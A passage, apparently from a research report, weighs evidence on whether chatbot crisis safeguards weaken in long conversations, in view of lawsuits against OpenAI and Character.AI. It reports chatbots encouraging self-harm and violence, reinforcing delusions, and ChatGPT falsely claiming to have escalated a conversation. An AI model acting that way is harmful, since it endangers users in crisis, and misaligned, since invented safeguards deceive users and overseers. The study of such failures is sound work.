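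The reports that doctors and patients send to regulators about drug side effects have similar limits. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that its database can't show how often a reaction occurs, because many reactions go unreported and publicity brings in more reports. Analysts partly address this by comparing reports across drugs. In the simplest version, the proportional reporting ratio, they divide the share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction by the share for all other drugs.

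A similar database for chatbots could record the length of the thread in every complaint. Suppose 60 of 200 complaints about long threads (30%) concerned a failed crisis response, compared with 15 of 100 complaints about short threads (15%). That twofold difference would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't show that long threads are twice as dangerous, because people in long threads may disclose crises more often or be more inclined to report a bad reply.

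Sometimes a few cases are enough to identify a cause. Doctors linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in 1961 largely through case reports, because the defects were so rare that several cases among babies whose mothers had taken the same drug could hardly be a coincidence. Suicidal crises are much more common. If more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT, some of them will die, and some of those will leave very long chat logs, whether or not the chatbot contributed.

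Legal scholars have asked how cases that reach trial differ from those that settle. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the parties go to trial mainly when they disagree about who will win. Let *p* be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning, *d* the defendant's estimate of that same chance, *J* the expected award, and *C* the extra cost to both sides of a trial compared with a settlement. A trial makes sense only if

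(*p* − *d*) × *J* > *C*

If the award would be $1 million and a trial would cost an extra $200,000, the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning must differ by more than 20 percentage points for the case to go to trial. When the evidence is clear, both sides make similar estimates and settle, so the cases left for trial are the close ones. In the simplest version of the theory, plaintiffs win about half of those cases, regardless of how well or badly defendants in general have behaved.

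That prediction assumes the two sides have equal stakes and equally good information, and the chatbot cases probably meet neither condition. A company facing dozens of similar suits has more to lose from one verdict than a single family has to gain, and it knows more about its own tests. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that when one side has private information, plaintiffs could win almost any share of trials. The general warning still applies. Suppose the longest conversations make the clearest cases. The companies would settle those on confidential terms, as Character.AI did with its first families, and the trials would involve shorter conversations or more ambiguous cases. The trials could then hide a real effect of conversation length. A collection of complaints can also make length appear to matter when it doesn't.

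### What a case series can do

A case series, a set of detailed accounts without a comparison group, can prove that a failure is possible. A single authentic log is enough to do this, and it can also disprove a company's claim that a certain reply is impossible. For example, ChatGPT's false claim to have escalated Allan Brooks's conversation proved that it could invent a safeguard.

Such accounts can also suggest how a failure happens. Carrier's objection to crisis lines and Raine's story excuse each point to a weakness specific enough to test, regardless of how many people had the same experience. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, likewise says that reports of people who became delusional while using a chatbot can suggest possible mechanisms, such as flattery that reinforces a belief, but can't establish that the chatbot caused or worsened the illness.

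Doctors have another way to learn from a single patient. If a symptom fades when the doctor stops a drug and returns when the patient takes it again, the drug is much more likely to be the cause. Doctors often can't risk giving the drug again, but a replay test of a chatbot allows both steps without involving the person who wrote the messages.

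## What do complete chat logs show, and does more history change the reply?

A replay test needs real conversations, which outsiders seldom have. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Several of the same researchers later gave excerpts from these logs to newer models and found that GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when given hundreds of additional earlier messages. This is the most direct evidence yet that a longer history can weaken a crisis response, but the self-harm result comes from only six people's logs.

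### Nineteen people's logs

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers advertised a survey about unintended harm from chatbots, and volunteers uploaded their logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, the support group whose reports Morrin and colleagues studied, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers kept only English logs that they could parse and that showed signs of delusion. The collection therefore can't show how common such cases are among chatbot users, and neither can the lawsuits. But it includes ordinary conversations as well as terrible ones, and the researchers, unlike plaintiffs, had no case to win by quoting the worst replies.

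The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was 82 because a few very long conversations contain most of the text. The shorter half of the conversations contains at most 8.5% of the messages.

Of the fourteen participants who supplied more than one conversation, twelve had their longest one in the first half of their history. One person had a conversation of 5,067 messages near the beginning of a 567-day log. This is another reason not to treat months of use as evidence of a long thread.

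Even a complete log is not an exact record of the model's input. When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT stores the alternatives as separate branches, and the researchers had to keep only one. An unsafe reply that a user asked ChatGPT to replace could therefore be missing from the analysis. The researchers also dropped hidden system messages, which can influence a reply.

The researchers had too many messages to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They defined 28 behaviors, called *codes*, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. The model scored each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, using the three previous messages as context. A score of at least 7 usually counted as a match, but the codes about harm required at least 9.

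To check Gemini's labels, the researchers labeled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority. That is good enough for broad patterns, but some codes were much less reliable. The human majority confirmed Gemini's label for seven of ten messages it had marked as discouraging self-harm, but for only three of ten it had marked as facilitating self-harm.

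### Replies to 69 suicidal messages

Two researchers read all 81 user messages that Gemini had labeled as suicidal and kept 69. They then checked how the chatbot responded in the three messages after each one, which would normally include two chatbot replies. The chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

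These percentages are slightly smoothed because the statistical method adds the equivalent of two extra cases. Removing the smoothing gives about 40 disclosures followed by discouragement and seven by encouragement. The researchers checked the 69 disclosures by hand but used Gemini to label the replies, so some of the seven may be mislabeled.

Gemini also probably missed many disclosures. It labeled 475 chatbot messages as discouraging self-harm. Even if three in ten of those labels were wrong, about 330 would be correct, but the chatbots normally sent only about 138 replies in the stretches after the 69 disclosures. Much of the discouragement must therefore have come at other times, perhaps because users made many disclosures that were too indirect for Gemini's high cut-off, or because the chatbots kept returning to the subject. If Gemini caught mainly the explicit disclosures, the 56.4%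 is weak evidence of how chatbots answered the indirect ones.

The researchers report conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence after the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. They put it at 17% in one passage, but at a third in the introduction and a chart caption. In the caption, they also report that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The third is more likely to be right, since it appears twice and the 17% looks like the discouragement figure used by mistake. If so, the chatbots encouraged violence about twice as often as they discouraged it. However, the human majority confirmed only three of the ten sampled messages that Gemini had labeled as facilitating violence.

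The chatbots clearly responded badly to many people in crisis. But these percentages, like OpenAI's test scores, don't separate early replies from late ones.

### What the length regression measures

The researchers also analyzed conversation length, but for a different purpose. They tested whether certain kinds of messages tend to come before a long continuation. For each code, they fitted this equation:

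log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest in a message, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. This ratio is calculated from the coefficient β₁.

Moore and colleagues suggest that romance and claims of sentience could cause long conversations or result from them, and that safeguards in these areas may degrade over many turns. The regression can't test for that decline. When a fraction *f* of a conversation's *L* messages has passed, *L* × (1 − *f*) remain, so comparing how many messages remain at the same *f* amounts to comparing the conversations' total lengths.

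Suppose one conversation has 1,000 messages, every second one romantic, and another has 100 messages, all about taxes. Halfway through, the first has 500 messages left and the second has 50, so the regression would associate romance with ten times as many remaining messages, even though the chatbot in the romantic conversation behaved the same way throughout. If the two conversations came from different people, the difference might also reflect their habits.

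Running the regression on crisis responses would have the same problem. For example, it could show that people have longer conversations when the chatbot discourages self-harm, but not that the chatbot discourages self-harm less often as a conversation goes on.

### Comparing each user's early and late disclosures

The logs allow a better test. Researchers could list each user's crisis disclosures, count how many messages came before each one in its thread, and have clinicians score the replies without knowing where in the thread each one came. They could then compare the scores for replies to the same user's early and late disclosures. Anything constant about the person, such as temperament or a lifelong illness, couldn't explain a difference.

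People who have both short and long threads are especially useful. Suppose Nora, the invented user from earlier, writes in the sixth message of a new thread that she wants to die, and two days later writes much the same thing in the 700th message of an old one. The same version of the model probably wrote both replies, and her condition may not have changed much in two days. Comparing replies from January and June would have neither advantage.

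The 69 disclosures are too few for this test, though. Suppose researchers divide them into 34 early ones and 35 late ones, and that the chatbot discourages self-harm after 56.4% of disclosures overall. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two halves would typically vary by chance, is

√[0.564 × 0.436 × (1/34 + 1/35)] ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

At the usual 5% level, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 23 percentage points. If the true difference were exactly that large, researchers would still miss it about half the time. For them to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would have to be 2.8 standard errors, or about 33 points. The share of disclosures followed by discouragement would have to fall from about 73% to 40%.

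The same calculation shows what larger collections could detect.

| Crisis disclosures, split in half | Difference needed to stand out | True difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 41, the number Alice Carrier's lawyers count | 30 points | 43 points |
| 69, from all 19 logs | 23 points | 33 points |
| 377, the number of flags in Adam Raine's log | 10 points | 14 points |
| 770 | 7 points | 10 points |

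If most of the flagged messages in Adam's log are real disclosures, his log alone would allow a more sensitive test than these 19 logs combined, but the result would apply only to him.

All these thresholds are too low because they assume that replies are independent. Ten disclosures on the same night will probably get similar replies, so they provide less information than ten from different weeks. Suppose the disclosures come in groups of five, and replies within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. For the 69 disclosures, the thresholds rise from 23 and 33 points to about 35 and 50.

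Only three of the 19 users sent more than four suicidal messages, so any comparison of early and late replies would depend heavily on those three people. Finding no difference would be very weak evidence that the safeguard holds up, because even a large decline could go undetected.

### Replaying real conversations with more history

Researchers can replay conversations to test the same disclosure with different amounts of history, so they don't have to wait for enough users to make both early and late disclosures. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with the logs of 18 users from the same collection.

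1. They divided the conversations into overlapping *windows* of up to 20 messages and selected windows in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviors. For the behaviors concerning self-harm, the user must already have expressed suicidal intent.
2. At each user message in a window, they gave a new model the real conversation up to that point and recorded its reply.
3. They discarded that reply and continued to the next user message with the original chatbot's reply back in place. The new model therefore couldn't change the course of the conversation.
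4. GPT-5.1 scored each new reply for the behavior in question.
5. They repeated the test on GPT-5.4 after adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation.

Suppose a window begins at message 401. GPT-5.4 replies once when given only the messages in the window, and again when also given messages 51 to 400. The user, their latest message and the model stay the same while the length changes, as the definition of a length effect requires.

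GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when no history was added, and in 41.1% when 350 messages were added.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been copying the original chatbot's behavior. To account for this, the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for how often the original chatbot had shown the same behavior earlier in the text. The table gives the remaining change for each 100 added messages.

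| Type of reply | Change per 100 added messages |
|---|---|
| Expressing romance, friendship or a special bond | about 6 points more common |
| Delusional content, such as claims of sentience | about 4 points more common |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | about 4 points less common |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | no clear effect |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | no clear effect |

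At four points per hundred messages, the change over 350 messages would be 14 points, roughly in line with the 11-point change for self-harm alone. The figures needn't match exactly, because the regression also covers violence and adjusts for the original chatbot's behavior.

The adjustment doesn't separate the effect of the number of messages from the effect of their content. The added history contains pet names, private jokes and the user's earlier distress, any of which could influence the reply. Researchers could test this by replacing the 350 real messages with 350 ordinary ones about cooking. If GPT-5.4 did just as badly, the amount of text would be enough to weaken the safeguard. If it did badly only after the real messages, something in their content would be responsible. The two problems might need different remedies.

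The choice of model mattered more than the added history. In the main test, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of replies, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o. This 40-point difference is nearly four times the effect of adding 350 messages.

### How reliable is the 11-point rise?

Some or all of the rise could be due to changes in which windows were tested as the history grew. A window that begins at message 60 can't have 350 earlier messages, so the researchers dropped it from that part of the test but kept it in the baseline with no added history.

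Suppose half the windows come from early in a conversation, where GPT-5.4 fails in 20% of replies, and half come from late in long conversations, where users are in a worse state and it fails in 40%. Suppose also that added history makes no difference. The baseline includes both groups, so its failure rate is 30%. The test with 350 added messages includes only the late group, so its failure rate is 40%. These rates almost exactly match the published result without any length effect.

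Comparing the same windows at every length would solve this problem. The researchers did so for replies that discourage violence and for delusional replies, but didn't publish that comparison for self-harm. Until they do, we can't attribute all 11 points to the added messages.

The result also comes from only 40 windows and six users. For comparison, the researchers estimate from six users that GPT-5.4 is 41 points better than GPT-4o at discouraging harm of either kind, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 to 54 points. An interval that wide around an 11-point difference could easily include zero, though the interval may be narrower when a model is compared with itself.

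Another weakness is that the grader, GPT-5.1, read all the preceding messages before scoring a reply, so it had more to read whenever GPT-5.4 did. If GPT-5.1 is worse at recognizing discouragement after 350 messages, failures would seem to increase even if GPT-5.4's replies were equally good. Giving the grader the same short excerpt each time would solve this, but it might then misunderstand some replies.

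The test also scored a reply to every user message in the window, including messages that weren't crisis disclosures. Someone who mentions suicide and then asks about dinner doesn't necessarily need another warning, so the 30.0% probably overstates how often GPT-5.4 failed when it mattered. The rise could still be real, but some of it may come from replies to less serious messages.

GPT-5.4 was also continuing conversations in which GPT-4o had written most of the chatbot's messages. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might never reach such a point in a conversation of its own. The test is therefore more realistic for a user who continues an old thread after the company has changed the model than for one who talks to the same model throughout.

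To see how closely a replay matches real use, the researchers also tested GPT-4o on these conversations. It produced delusional content in 50.3% of the relevant replies, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots, and facilitated harm in 6.7%, compared with 11.7%. The researchers expected an improvement because they had chosen the original conversations for their bad replies. They also note that the replay lacked ChatGPT's standing instructions and memory, and may have used a different version of GPT-4o. They tested the version dated November 20, 2024, which predates the April 2025 update that features in many of the lawsuits.

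On self-harm, however, the replay was close to the original. GPT-4o discouraged it in 30.0% of replies in the replay, compared with 28.0% for the original chatbots. This is some evidence that the missing features didn't greatly distort the crisis-response results, at least with the short histories in the main test.

### Tests with simulated users

Simulated conversations are less realistic than people's own logs, but researchers can control them more closely. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a single simulated conversation about the belief that reality is a computer simulation. The team tested replies at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Moore and colleagues report that the team coded 200 prompts by hand.

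GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored worst for safety, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a later paper on the same subject, says the main result is that accumulated context affects models differently. It also notes that the test covered only five models and used a loosely controlled script. The whole test used one story, and a different story might have affected the same models differently. The test also mainly concerned delusions, so it is only indirect evidence about replies to suicidal messages.

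Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the ChatGPT app in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote the messages of a simulated user with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants pasted these messages into ChatGPT and scored every reply. The team ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and another 14 with GPT-5, then repeated both sets through the API, which software developers use to access the models.

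In the app, the two models referred the user to outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and increased until near the end. Totals alone would not show this difference, which is the problem with the published totals from Adam's log.

GPT-4o's decline resembles the one OpenAI described in August 2025, but it doesn't show that the length of the conversation was the cause. Kimi K2 wrote new messages in response to what ChatGPT said, so the messages at turn 18 differed from those at turn 4. GPT-4o may have stopped mentioning help because it had already done so, or because the user had changed the subject. The two human graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviors.

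More referrals don't always mean better judgment. In one conversation with GPT-5, the simulated user claimed to have called the 988 line, then to be in an ambulance, then to be at the hospital, while apparently chatting the whole time. GPT-5 responded positively and never questioned the story.

Moore and colleagues ran their replay tests through the API, and they suspect that their results underestimate bad behavior in real use. But Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, which would make a replay look worse than real use. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so researchers can't correct API results by assuming that the app is always safer or always more dangerous.

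The model behind a name can also change. In August 2025, the GPT-5 model in the API showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In October, the model with the same name showed far more good than bad. Someone who replays a user's log months later may be testing a very different model.

### What the experiments mean for the lawsuits

The experiments give some support to the allegation that ChatGPT became less likely to direct people to help as they kept talking. GPT-4o did this in the app with simulated users, and GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often after longer real histories. Carrier's lawyers describe a similar change, but over eighteen months and probably across several threads, while each experiment covers a single conversation.

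GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies more often when it was given more history, which also lends some support to the suits about delusions, including those of Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks. The estimate of four points per hundred messages shouldn't be applied to the 1,460 messages that Irwin sent in two days, because the researchers tested no more than 400 added messages and nobody has said how many threads Irwin used.

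The evidence is much weaker for the most serious allegation, that long conversations led ChatGPT to encourage suicide or help with it. The 19 logs suggest that chatbots do sometimes encourage or facilitate self-harm, but adding history had no clear effect on how often GPT-5.4 facilitated harm. That result may not apply to the older GPT-4o. The researchers tested added history only on GPT-5.4, which never facilitated self-harm in the main test, whereas GPT-4o did so in 3.0% of replies.

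The results are mixed on the claim by Zane Shamblin's lawyers that GPT-4o made ChatGPT more dangerous. GPT-4o produced more delusional and romantic replies than the earlier GPT-4 Turbo, but it also discouraged self-harm more often, in 30.0% of replies compared with 16.6%. The comparison with GPT-5.4 suggests that OpenAI could eventually do much better, but not that it could have done so when GPT-4o was in use.

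None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's memory, so they can't show whether keeping each thread short would have protected someone like Irwin.

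## What must be proved in court, and would a verdict settle the question?

A jury could reach a verdict in most of these cases without deciding whether long conversations weaken safeguards. A family can win even if ChatGPT answered suicidal messages just as badly at the start of a thread as at the end. Proving that the replies got worse is not enough to win, because the family must still connect them to the death.

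### Where length enters each claim

According to MLex's case summary *Artificial Intelligence*, the Raines allege that ChatGPT had a defective design and lacked adequate warnings, and they base each of these claims on both negligence and strict liability. They also sue for wrongful death and under California's Unfair Competition Law. Under *strict liability*, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the company was careless.

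| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Is a length effect necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | an unsafe design caused the harm | only if the alleged defect is that safeguards weaken with length |
| Failure to warn | the company gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew of or could have known of, and this contributed to the harm | only if the missing warning is about length |
| Negligence | carelessness caused the harm | no, though knowing of one makes the company look more careless |
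| Wrongful death | one of the wrongs above caused the death | only if that other claim needs one |
| Consumer deception | the company misled customers | no, and knowledge of a possible one may be enough |

The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A family could argue that ChatGPT never ends a conversation about suicide, or that it stops suggesting a crisis line after the user objects once, without proving that either fault gets worse as a conversation goes on. But proof that safeguards weaken in longer conversations would help the family under the second test if the remedy was inexpensive,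 such as moving the user to a new thread.

A claim that OpenAI should have warned people about long conversations depends more on their length than the other claims do. The family would need to show that the risk was real and that OpenAI knew of it, or could have known from the best science available at the time. OpenAI publicly admitted the risk in August 2025, four months after Adam Raine died, so his parents need earlier evidence. Mathias Habib died eight months after the admission, so his family can easily prove that OpenAI knew, but OpenAI can reply that it had told the public. A company blog post is a weak warning for a 15-year-old in Lebanon, but his parents would still have to show that a better one would have changed the outcome.

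Mondaq expects failure-to-warn claims to matter more for chatbots than they have for social media. The risks it lists include emotional dependence, false statements and the reinforcement of delusions, all of which can occur even if safeguards don't weaken as a conversation gets longer.

In a negligence case, what OpenAI knew could matter more than how much safeguards weaken in long conversations. If its staff had reason to suspect the weakening and released the model without testing long conversations, a jury could call that careless. The family would also have to show that testing would have led to a fix. Such tests might have found a high failure rate at every length, and fixing that could also have saved someone. Some families add a claim of *negligence per se*, which treats breaking a safety law as negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that Zane Shamblin's parents cite California's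 laws against manslaughter and aiding suicide. The number of messages in a thread isn't an element of either crime.

In a deception case, a state can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. Suppose a company advertises its crisis safeguards as reliable after its own tests have shown them failing twice as often in long conversations. Even if a better experiment later found that those tests were flawed and that length made no difference, the state could still argue that the company had no reasonable basis for the advertisement at the time. Florida's consumer law allows civil penalties only against companies that knew or should have known that their conduct was deceptive.

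OpenAI could defeat the strict-liability claims without addressing whether its safeguards fail in long conversations if judges accept that ChatGPT isn't a product. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI made this argument in October to a federal court in Florida, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Claims for negligence and deception would survive such a ruling, and they depend least on how long the conversations were.

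### Two causal questions

In a civil case, the plaintiff must usually prove each point by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that it is more likely true than not. In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts divide causation into two questions, a division that also fits here. *General causation* is whether long use can weaken a chatbot's safeguards at all. *Specific causation* is whether that happened to this user and led to this death.

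In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate continue alongside the one over his mother's death. Legal Newsline quotes him as saying that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. Courts could therefore reach different conclusions about cause in the two suits, even though both involve the same log and model.

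Courts sometimes use a statistical shortcut to get from the general question to the specific one. If exposure multiplies a risk by *R*, the share of exposed cases that would not have happened without it is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

This exceeds 50% only when *R* is greater than 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court, applying California law, required parents who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

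The replay results for GPT-5.4 would fall well short of that line. Its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 added messages, so *R* is about 1.37 and the share is 27%. Even if the whole rise was real, about 73 of every 100 failures after the longer history would have happened anyway. Comparing models gives a share above the line. GPT-4o failed in 70.0% of replies in the main test and GPT-5.4 in 30.0%, so *R* is 2.3 and the share is 57%. A lawyer might therefore have a stronger case blaming the model than the length of the conversation, although OpenAI would answer that GPT-5.4 didn't exist when most of these people died.

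Both calculations concern bad replies, and a family must still show that a bad reply contributed to the death. Many people receive a bad reply and survive, and some would have died after a good one. Doubling is also not a fixed rule, because a family can add evidence about the individual, such as a message in which the user says that the chatbot has changed his mind. California juries need to find only that the company's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, even if there were other causes. OpenAI's point that Adam had been suicidal for years therefore doesn't defeat the suit by itself, and a jury may divide responsibility by percentage.

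### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act, so an earlier wrong did not count as the legal cause of the death. California still follows a version of this rule. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that a merely negligent defendant is not liable if the person who died understood what he was doing and could have controlled it, but may be liable if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the defendant intended to cause serious mental distress, the family needs to show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

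This gives the Raines another reason to have changed their theory from recklessness to intentional misconduct. But their lawyers would have to show an intention to make a teenager suffer, not just an intention to keep him talking.

The families can reasonably argue, against the traditional rule, that a suicide should not excuse someone whose duty was to guard against it. Courts have accepted this reasoning for hospitals that take in suicidal patients, and it could also apply to a crisis safeguard, which exists because some users will be suicidal. But the families would have difficulty showing that OpenAI owed such a duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to impose one on church counselors who had talked with a suicidal young man, partly because they lacked the control over him that a hospital has over a patient.

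OpenAI makes a related argument in the suits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI says a therapist's duty to protect other people doesn't apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

In court, how long someone used a chatbot could matter more than the length of any one conversation. Months of daily use make it easier to argue that the chatbot caused the mental state in which the person died, but they also give the company more messages in which to find evidence of other causes.

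### What an expert would have to show

Jurors can't judge from a transcript alone whether a conversation's length changed the model's replies, so each side would probably call experts. The judge first decides whether the jury may hear them.

In federal court, Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, properly applied. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. California judges, under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), exclude expert opinions that are speculative or that the expert's own material doesn't support. For new scientific techniques, *People v. Kelly* (1976)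 also requires general acceptance among the relevant scientists.

An expert who relied only on the published replay test would face hard questions in either system. The test's self-harm result comes from six users' logs and a newer model than the one named in most of the suits, so a judge could reasonably find too large a gap between that experiment and a claim about Adam Raine.

A replay of the user's own log, on the version of GPT-4o that the user had, would be much stronger evidence. If the expert repeated each run many times and had clinicians score the replies, the variation between runs and the clinicians' disagreements would supply an error rate. California's extra rule could still be an obstacle, because replay tests are so new that scientists have had little time to accept or reject them. The federal and San Francisco courts might therefore rule differently on the same evidence.

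Simple counts would help less. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), Mathias Habib's father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. That might move a jury, but an expert would have to explain what the number implies about the replies and how often the words came up in Mathias's other sessions.

### How far the cases have got

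The three main rulings so far have decided narrow points.

| Ruling | What the judge decided | What the judge assumed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, May 2025 | the design and warning claims could proceed | assumed that the mother's allegations were true |
| San Francisco coordination, February 2026 | one judge should manage twelve cases together | made no findings about any conversation |
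| Soelberg's estate, April 2026 | the federal suit could continue beside the state one | compared the allegations and left the cause of both deaths open |

National Law Review reports that in the Garcia case, Judge Anne Conway allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' First Amendment rights but wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A ruling that the output was protected might have ended much of the case before anyone examined the chat logs.

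In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate and paused all twelve cases until the courts assigned a trial judge. He barred discovery motions in the meantime but told the parties to keep negotiating about any gaps in what they had exchanged. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines, who had sued first, and the bank that represents Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it.

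At a hearing on July 24, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could take years. By early December, no judge was known to have ruled on the merits of any of the coordinated cases.

Social media litigation suggests how a chatbot trial might go. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand. Mondaq quotes her court as finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content" on the platform. That reasoning suits complaints about a chatbot's memory or about conversations that never end, but it suits a complaint about a single terrible reply less well, because the reply is itself content.

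OpenAI has asked federal judges to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State suits. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that the company renewed the Florida State request on November 25, after the plaintiffs amended their claims.

Florida filed its *Complaint* against OpenAI in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The eight states that sued in October want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. Their complaints also cover poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes, as Bernard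 and Hendrix note. A state could win a large penalty on these grounds without the court considering any long conversations.

### What discovery could bring

The lawyers who asked for coordination expected to exchange terabytes of data. Four kinds of material would bear on length:

- **Full transcripts**, with the position of each message in its thread and the version of the model that replied.
- **Classifier scores with dates.** These would show what OpenAI's systems registered at the time, and whether a person or another safeguard acted on it.
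- **Internal tests by length.** These could show both the size of any effect and when OpenAI learned of it, which matters most for failure to warn.
- **A sample of ordinary users' chats.** Only this would supply the denominator.

A large sample of logs could be very informative. In the copyright litigation, judges made OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymized logs. If a similar sample had only one user message per log, and 0.05% of those messages showed signs of suicidal thinking, it would contain about 10,000 such messages. If half came early in conversations and half came late, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about three percentage points between the two groups, under the same simple assumptions as the earlier calculation for 69 disclosures. Most conversations are short, so researchers would need to deliberately include more of the long ones.

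OpenAI may also withhold some tests as confidential communications with its lawyers, though plaintiffs can challenge this. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a federal judge ordered Meta to look again at 300 documents it had withheld in the social media cases.

### Who would get to read it

A court can order a company to produce chat logs soon after a lawsuit is filed. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Kahn of San Francisco told OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to give his chat logs to her lawyers by April 17, about a week after she sued. The order didn't make the logs public, so researchers couldn't use them to study ChatGPT's replies.

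In the Tumbler Ridge dispute, OpenAI wants to keep the shooter's full chat history sealed from the public, arguing that its release could harm a police investigation. Yet it has published figures from that history in its own defense. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The government of British Columbia and the local school district object that sealing would hide more than 29,000 messages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts.

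Outsiders can't even reconcile those totals. If ChatGPT replied once to each of 10,000 messages, the total would be about 20,000. The larger count may cover another account or a longer period, but only someone with the log can check. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing for December 17 on a request by Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, to open the records.

The public is more likely to see discovery material as a case approaches trial. Once lawyers file it in support of an argument about the merits, federal judges in California require compelling reasons to seal it. California's state courts also presume that such records are open, and a judge who seals them must find an interest that outweighs public access and seal no more than necessary. A judge may well seal a suicidal person's messages, but probably wouldn't seal a table of failure rates by conversation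 length that included no names or text, unless OpenAI could show that it was a trade secret.

The parties can settle before any of this happens, as they did in the Character.AI cases. OpenAI would have the strongest reason to settle just before it had to file a damaging table. The family would also have good reasons to accept, including money, certainty and not having to hear their child's last messages read out in court.

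### Two hypothetical verdicts

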